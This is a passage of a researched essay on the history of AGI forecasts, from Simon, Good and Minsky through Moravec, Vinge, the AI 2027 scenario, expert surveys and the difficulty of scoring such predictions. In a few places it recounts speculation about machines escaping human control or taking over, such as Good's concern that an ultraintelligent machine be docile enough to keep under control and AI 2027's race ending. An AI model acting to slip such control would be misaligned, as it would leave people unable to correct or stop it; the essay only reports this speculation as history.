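The chess prediction was off by thirty years, since no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Strong players doubted it from the start. One recalled laughing at it because he had seen the articles on Newell and Simon's chess program and "knew too much about chess". His recollection, which appears in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, misdates the speech to 1956. No comparable result can settle the music prediction, because critics disagree about what has aesthetic value and may judge a piece differently once they know that a computer wrote it.

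Edward Feigenbaum, one of Simon's students, and the historian Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the first generation of researchers believed a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. Chess mattered so much to them because, if this was true, they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks. A champion chess program would therefore have been a milestone on the way to general intelligence. Newell and Simon had some grounds for confidence, because by 1957 they had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic and were working on another, the General Problem Solver. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell then turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibility that stopped these programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. He was still working on this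 problem in the last decade of his life.

Simon's most quoted forecast came in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon was trying to work out what jobs people would have in 1980. He used the economic principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. By the same logic, people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment over rough ground, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems, and providing services that people want from another person face to face.

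Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have been predicting human-level machine intelligence. The argument is only half convincing. Comparative advantage gives people work even if machines are better at everything, so it doesn't imply that there is anything machines can't do. Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the one about people's remaining jobs with "Economically", which suggests that he expected machines to be able to do any job by 1980, but that using them would often not pay. That forecast was badly wrong, but in context it involved little of the upheaval that readers now imagine. Simon pictured a workplace in which people were "somewhat less involved" in the daily work and somewhat more involved in looking after the system that did it, so a visitor might not have noticed that anything historic had happened.

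### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, expected an arrival that would be much harder to miss. According to his references, he had been writing about the idea since a 1951 book review. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, an IBM research report, Good (1959) already used the word "explosion". He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design a better one, and machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

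The version that everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
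4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

People will therefore never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault because they mostly follow from the definition. The fourth also assumes that improving a machine doesn't become harder so quickly that each round of redesign yields less than the one before. Good did not argue for this assumption in 1965. In an earlier essay (Good 1962, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*), he had allowed that there might be a ceiling to machine intelligence but thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become unbalanced, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large.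 One of the book's editors added that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might hold up even a very intelligent machine for a long time.

The argument also starts from a machine far above human level, so Good had to explain how one could be built. In the 1962 essay, he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby but had spent only about a million of them on the human form. Once engineers had the lizard, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design one that was larger and far more economical. At that point science would develop explosively, which he defined as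 far faster than any science had before.

B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He offered no evidence for that figure. If he was right, machines will pass through human level almost at once, and people will have little time to argue about whether they have reached it. That argument could go on for years if the next step is slow or expensive.

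Good changed his estimate several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This was his estimate if it happened within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he wrote, "for what it is worth", that his guess was 1978. He put the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion. In his 1965 paper he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected one within a few decades. According to Muehlhauser, the text gives the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good also suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

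The last of those dates passed in 2004. He was more accurate about the machine's design. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, trained partly by rewards and penalties and unusually good with language, which is a fair description of today's language models. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons. His political predictions were less accurate. In the 1962 essay, the American and Russian machines meet at a summit and decide to merge. D. F. Jones used much the same idea for a horror story in *Colossus* four years later.

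### Minsky and the magazine

Marvin Minsky's published forecasts are vaguer than Good's. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

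Minsky is better known for a different quotation. On 20 November 1970 *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person". Darrach quoted Minsky as saying, "with quiet certitude", that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought the timetable a little wishful and commonly asked for 15 years instead.

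Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI, by McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, that describe Minsky's fury and a letter or long rebuttal he wrote at the time. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but according to Raphael, the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything.

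There are other reasons to doubt Darrach's article. He misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that with the right equipment and instructions Shakey could travel around the moon for months without direction from earth, gathering rocks and laying planks over crevices, but Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

This evidence is enough reason to stop treating "three to eight years" as Minsky's forecast, but it doesn't show that he was cautious. He later said that he had really shared McCarthy's view at the time, which was that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years of hard work. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that estimate before 1981, and no similar remark by McCarthy before 1977. The estimate also fits badly with what Minsky published in 1967, under his own name and with no journalist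 involved. The rebuttal might clarify what he believed, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anybody had a copy.

### What their colleagues thought

Two years after the *Life* article, a larger group of 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, said when they expected computing systems with adult human-level intelligence. Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published the results in 1973. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected such systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the total is 101% because of rounding). He took the figures from a paper by Firschein and colleagues, which reprinted them in a clearer form. According to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), that paper was mainly a study of plausible AI applications using the Delphi method, in which experts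 answer questionnaires over several rounds.

In calendar years, Michie's respondents can be set beside the famous names:

| Forecast | Expected development | When |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | People speak of machines thinking without contradiction | By 2000 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | By 1967 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | By 1980 |
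| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines and science explodes | 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1992 to 1997 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |
| *Life*, 1970, in words Minsky denied | Average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
| Michie's survey, 27% | Adult human level | By 1992 |
| Michie's survey, 32% | Adult human level | 1992 to 2022 |
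| Michie's survey, 42% | Adult human level | After 2022 |

Roughly three-quarters of Michie's respondents expected to wait until after 1992, later than both Simon's date and the 1978 that Good had proposed ten years before. The median answer lies between 1992 and 2022. Darrach's account of researchers who commonly asked for 15 years also looks doubtful, since that would have meant 1985 and at most 27% of the respondents could have agreed. However, the *Life* interviews and the survey may have drawn on different people. The survey was also small, and it seems nobody asked the respondents how sure they were.

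The 27% were wrong on any sensible definition of AGI. The 32% are harder to judge because their window closed in 2022, just as language models were becoming widely known. Anyone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived with the early models could say the 32% were right, while everyone else would say the 42% were.

Famous quotations are also a biased sample because most early AI papers, as Muehlhauser notes, give no date for human-level intelligence. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Some who did write about timing hedged heavily. In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He thought this left about 15 years in which people could use a close partnership with computers, but added that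 the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### The doubters

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but he soon sounded much more cautious than Minsky or McCarthy. At a panel discussion in 1961 he accepted that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine, but somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, and nobody could. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which no single component did a simple, describable job. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines becoming cleverer than people and beginning to take over was "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to face it.

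John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, was on the same panel and was even less impressed. McCarthy told him that his picture of the subject was almost completely false because it was based on computers as they then were. Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might turn out to be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times faster than a 704.) He also offered to bet that the 704 could one day read print faster than a person. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

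The most thorough critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He looked at game-playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in each field researchers had succeeded quickly with simple cases and then met unexpected difficulty. They assumed the early success was a first step towards full intelligence. Dreyfus compared them to alchemists, who got some real results with their methods and concluded that they would eventually make gold.

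Dreyfus also had an explanation for the slowdown. The programs of the time followed explicit rules and worked through lists of possibilities. He argued that a good chess player instead starts with a vague awareness of the whole board, which draws her attention to the area that matters, and only then counts out moves. Likewise, people understand an ambiguous sentence from its context without first listing its possible meanings. If these abilities do not consist of following rules, adding more rules will not produce them.

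AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or were rude to him. In a 1968 memo, Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, accused him of a series of fallacies. The year before, Dreyfus had lost a game of chess to an MIT program, which his critics enjoyed enormously. The loss refuted him less than they supposed, because he had reported how badly chess programs played at the time he wrote. Muehlhauser finds that the field hardly answered the criticism, and that researchers who did reply often misrepresented it in ways anyone could detect by checking the original.

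Dreyfus was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. He would write that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages make clear, he meant a computer that people had programmed with the techniques of the day. Read that way, his claims hold up well. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He did not argue this in detail, and he concedes that he cannot know what he would have thought of the report in 1965. Later developments support his judgment, though, because neural networks eventually learned to handle context and ambiguity without programmers writing down the rules.

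The doubters were not always right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who attacked the field in a 1961 book, relied heavily on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of logic. Muehlhauser gave up on the book after four chapters. As far as he could see, Taube never explained why the theorem should rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains.

### How the subject went quiet

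Historians disagree about when the early optimism ended. The American government stopped paying for machine translation after a committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Around 1973 DARPA, the American military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill also wrote a critical report that led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from 1975 its "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

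Both accounts can be true, since researchers could have plenty of money and still stop talking about general intelligence. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, remembered explosive growth at the MIT AI Lab when he arrived as a first-year student in 1974. When he came back as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". The methods did not carry over to larger problems. Nilsson says the field turned during the 1970s from general problem-solvers to expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject.

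Expert systems set off a second boom in the early 1980s. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser reviewed the publicity of the period and judged that most of it was about profitable narrow programs. Even this publicity made older researchers wary, and in 1984, near the height of the boom, several of them held a panel to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high again. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of the need to prevent an "AI Winter".

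Very few people were still predicting when a machine with general intelligence would arrive. Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on the question between Michie's and one in 2005. A later search for forecasts published by individuals found only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three were made by extrapolating the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

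## How did later commentators picture the arrival, and how good were their dates?

Narrow expert systems boomed in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, the United States set up a research consortium in response, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Even the grander publicity was more modest than it first appeared. Muehlhauser found a 1982 *Fortune* article whose writer began by ranking genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, then spent most of the article on how hard it was to make very simple programs work. Two years later the same writer told readers that expert systems no more deserved to be called intelligent than many ordinary programs did.

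People who still expected general intelligence needed another reason to think it was coming, and they usually cited the falling price of computing.

### Dates from the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how many computer instructions a piece of nerve tissue is worth. He took his answer from the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The calculation in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, has four steps:

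1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement at one point in the image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to work out one such signal. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.
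4. Humanlike machines make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when a computer of that power costs $1,000. At the rate prices were falling, that would happen in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a computer with about a thirtieth of that power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess.

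The third step looks the shakiest, but the date doesn't depend on it much. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled up from the retina by counting neurons instead of comparing volumes, and got a figure ten times smaller. If computers double in power every year, as he thought they were doing in the late 1990s, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years.

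He expected the hardware in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he put the arrival of a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities at 2040. He also expected person-sized robots by 2010, about as clever as lizards, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but no robot on sale did all of these tasks.

The hardware date has held up well. Graphics cards costing between one and two thousand dollars reached roughly 100 trillion simple operations a second in the early 2020s. But Moravec badly underestimated how much computation learning would take. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Moravec's $1,000 computer would have needed more than 6,000 years to perform that many. He did foresee that large computers would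 do the training and that companies would then copy the results into cheap machines. But the large computers he suggested were perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the cheap ones, and one of them would still have taken about six years to train GPT-4.

A more basic objection is that enough computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what to do with it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", steady work that people can forecast fairly well, from "insight", which they can't. A date based on computing power is sound only if AGI needs no new insights, and forecasters often don't show that this is so. Moravec had a partial answer. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers were short of money and kept using machines that ran about a million instructions a second. Their computers began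 to improve quickly after 1990, and programs were soon reading text, recognising speech and driving long distances. If he was right, a lack of hardware had been holding back ideas that people already had.

Moravec pictured the arrival as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had been rising for half a century, and he expected it to cover the peaks in about another fifty years. As it rose, more and more people would sense a mind in the machines, until the presence of that mind was "self-evident". He expected the engineers who built the machines to be the last to admit it. The order has been a little different so far, since machines learned to hold a conversation before they could reliably fold laundry.

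Ray Kurzweil took the same kind of reasoning much further. Armstrong and Sotala describe his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as treating biological evolution, technology and computing as a single accelerating process, with the steady improvement of computer chips as a key input. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He also predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, when he made the prediction.

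Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had volunteers mark the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book for their paper *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They found his record "surprisingly good" but his own assessment of it very inaccurate, and they took that inaccuracy as a reason to doubt his later predictions.

### What Vinge thought people would see

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics, paid more attention to what the arrival would look like. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has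 not yet ended.

Vinge based the dates largely on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. Even with a doubling every year, that would add about 33 years. Vinge accepted that the singularity might then never happen. If so, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and people would probably see the period as a golden age.

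If the singularity was coming, he expected several symptoms:

- Critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while.
- Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite.
- Radical ideas would become commonplace in months instead of decades. (He thought this was already happening, but allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.)
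- Writers in other fields would find it as hard to imagine the future as science-fiction writers already did.

Vinge expected the singularity to loom larger for years until everyone was used to the idea, but thought it would probably still come as a surprise when it happened. He imagined the researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". The human era would then be over within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

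He also described a quieter and, he thought, probably easier route, in which people and computers might become superhuman together as networks and interfaces improved. He wrote that this was already under way, though in most cases the developers didn't recognise it for what it was. He reckoned that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Superhuman intelligence that came about this way might have no specific date of arrival.

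### AGI as a company goal

After 2010, many of the best-known dates for AGI came from company leaders who hoped to build it themselves. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and in 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) dates the term's move into the mainstream to 2018, when OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more to pursue AGI, at the time the largest funding round for any private technology start-up.

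By then the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, though they weren't always talking about the same thing. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Four months later he wrote that his company knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026, or much later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Altman has also described an undramatic arrival, in which somebody builds AGI and the world mostly carries on as before, with faster growth.

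### A month-by-month plot

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is much more specific. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been a researcher at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, through dated chapters. In mid-2025 companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, but the agents bungle many tasks. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and training a model that is especially good at AI research. During 2027 AI takes over all the coding and then becomes superintelligent. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

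Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 people. They wanted predictions specific enough for others to check later.

Each detail added to a plot makes the whole story less likely but tends to make it more convincing to readers. The title also misled people. The group later added a note to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two are consistent, because a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI would probably arrive after 2030. Gary Marcus compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could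 be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

The scenario is at least specific enough to grade. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The group was grading its own predictions, but it published the individual results and chose the averaging method that made the scenario look less accurate.

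### Hype, and forecasts that were too cautious

Belsunces Gonçalves offers a sociological explanation for all these futures. Ordinary hype makes promises that people can soon check, so disappointment often follows. His term "deep hype" describes promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which are nearly impossible to check and so keep money and attention coming. Investors must hurry in case AGI is close, and its absence doesn't count as failure because it may still be far off. Companies also gain authority by presenting themselves as the right people to steer the transformation. Vague definitions of AGI help them by leaving the promise open.

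His account of the incentives is convincing. He also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but his paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements, and he doesn't test whether the dates move with funding rounds. A forecaster's incentives also don't determine whether the forecast is accurate, since people can profit from saying something true.

Some of the aggressive forecasts have proved more accurate than the sceptical ones. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a story about the years to 2026. He got many things wrong, but he anticipated models that reason step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but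 basically reasonable history". Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so he was not a neutral judge, but the export controls and the training costs are documented.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides broader evidence. The 421 forecasters were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which biology experts and people with excellent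 forecasting records drastically underestimated how much AI would help novices in biology.

These results don't show that AGI is close. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was too small to mean much. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, yet Vinge's looming singularity had not become a leading public concern by the end of 2025.

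### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet error

Individual successes are easy to pick out afterwards, so it helps to look at many forecasts together. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 published dates for human-level AI from a larger database of predictions going back to the 1950s. They reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, often by fifty years.

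They reported that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Commentators have often cited this work as evidence that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away and that experts know no more than anyone else about when it will come.

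The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" could mean an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who relied on experts. Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while Ben Goertzel did not. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

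Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were the most optimistic group, perhaps because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. They and the futurists tended to say AGI was "about twenty years" away, a tendency that was much weaker among other AI researchers. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, and the sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a related collection came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

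The resemblance to failed predictions is also less damning than it sounds, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then. That excludes nearly all the long-range predictions.

Another popular theory is that people place the arrival just within their own lifetimes, in time for the technology to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law. If it were true, a 70-year-old would expect a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation in the same set of predictions as -0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala had tested the theory another way and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The theory may be more accurate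 for technologies that would actually save people from dying, such as copying a mind into a computer. Pattie Maes of MIT reportedly saw the pattern in predictions of that kind, but nobody kept her data.

### Surveys of experts

Surveys avoid some of this bias because researchers choose whom to ask. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, respondents typically gave even odds of human-level machines by some time between 2040 and 2050. Later surveys led by Katja Grace used a stricter definition. Their median forecast was about 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Between the last two surveys, the forecast date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

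Two surveys a year apart shouldn't differ by 13 years if experts have a stable way of estimating the date. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that rewording a question can move the date by ten to fifteen years even if the definition stays the same. It also reports that, on some measures, forecasts on the site Metaculus have moved from AGI in about 50 years to AGI in about five. RAND treats the agreement between surveys, forecasting sites and computing-power models as a stronger signal than any of them alone. It is somewhat stronger, but the three aren't fully independent, because the people behind them read the same news about the same models.

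People still cite the 2047 figure as the latest large survey result, though the researchers surveyed gave it in 2023, before most of the recent progress.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since *AI 2027* and changed its main milestone. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

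| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's central date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained their first change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mainly by how fast AI agents were improving at coding. The November change came from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months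 earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028.

These forecasts are serious, but the biggest single reason they changed was one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the case for 2027 is much weaker at the lower end of that range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have revised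 their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing.

The November dates would not apply if governments slowed AI development. The group's sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes that the United States and China agree on a temporary pause, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

### Why some forecasts cannot be scored

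Scoring a forecast requires a probability and an agreed outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the two, so lower scores are better. A forecast that gave an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 would score 0.04 if AGI had arrived by then and 0.64 if it hadn't. Someone who counts the early language models as AGI would record 0.04, while someone who thinks the definition in OpenAI's charter is still unmet would record 0.64.

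Forecasters can avoid this by naming something observable. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 nearly does so, though somebody still has to specify the test. Armstrong and colleagues contrast such predictions with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, because a reader has to study the paper to work out what would count as one.

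Even a precisely defined forecast can become impossible to score. Epoch AI's forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for AI persuasion in 2025, but the company dropped the category in April. A measurable quantity may also have no clear connection to the event people care about. The AI Futures Project used to base its dates on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what task length would qualify an AI as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

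Their newer milestones are clearer than "AGI", but they depend on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face, so outsiders might have to rely on what the company says. Mowshowitz points out that people who talk about timelines may be predicting a particular ability, a physical effect on the world, the point at which humans can no longer change course, or human extinction. He considers only extinction unambiguous.

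RAND lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about half of the days to which they give a 50% chance of rain, but nobody can yet run that check on people who give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a particular year.

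## What happened when machines passed the Turing test and won at chess and Go?

Predicted dates for AGI are hard to check because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Some researchers therefore looked for achievements that anyone could recognise and that they thought only a generally intelligent machine could manage. Machines have now managed the three most famous ones. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and language models have recently passed several versions of the Turing test. Almost nobody concluded from any of these that general intelligence had arrived, and people still argue about whether that was reasonable.

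### Chess

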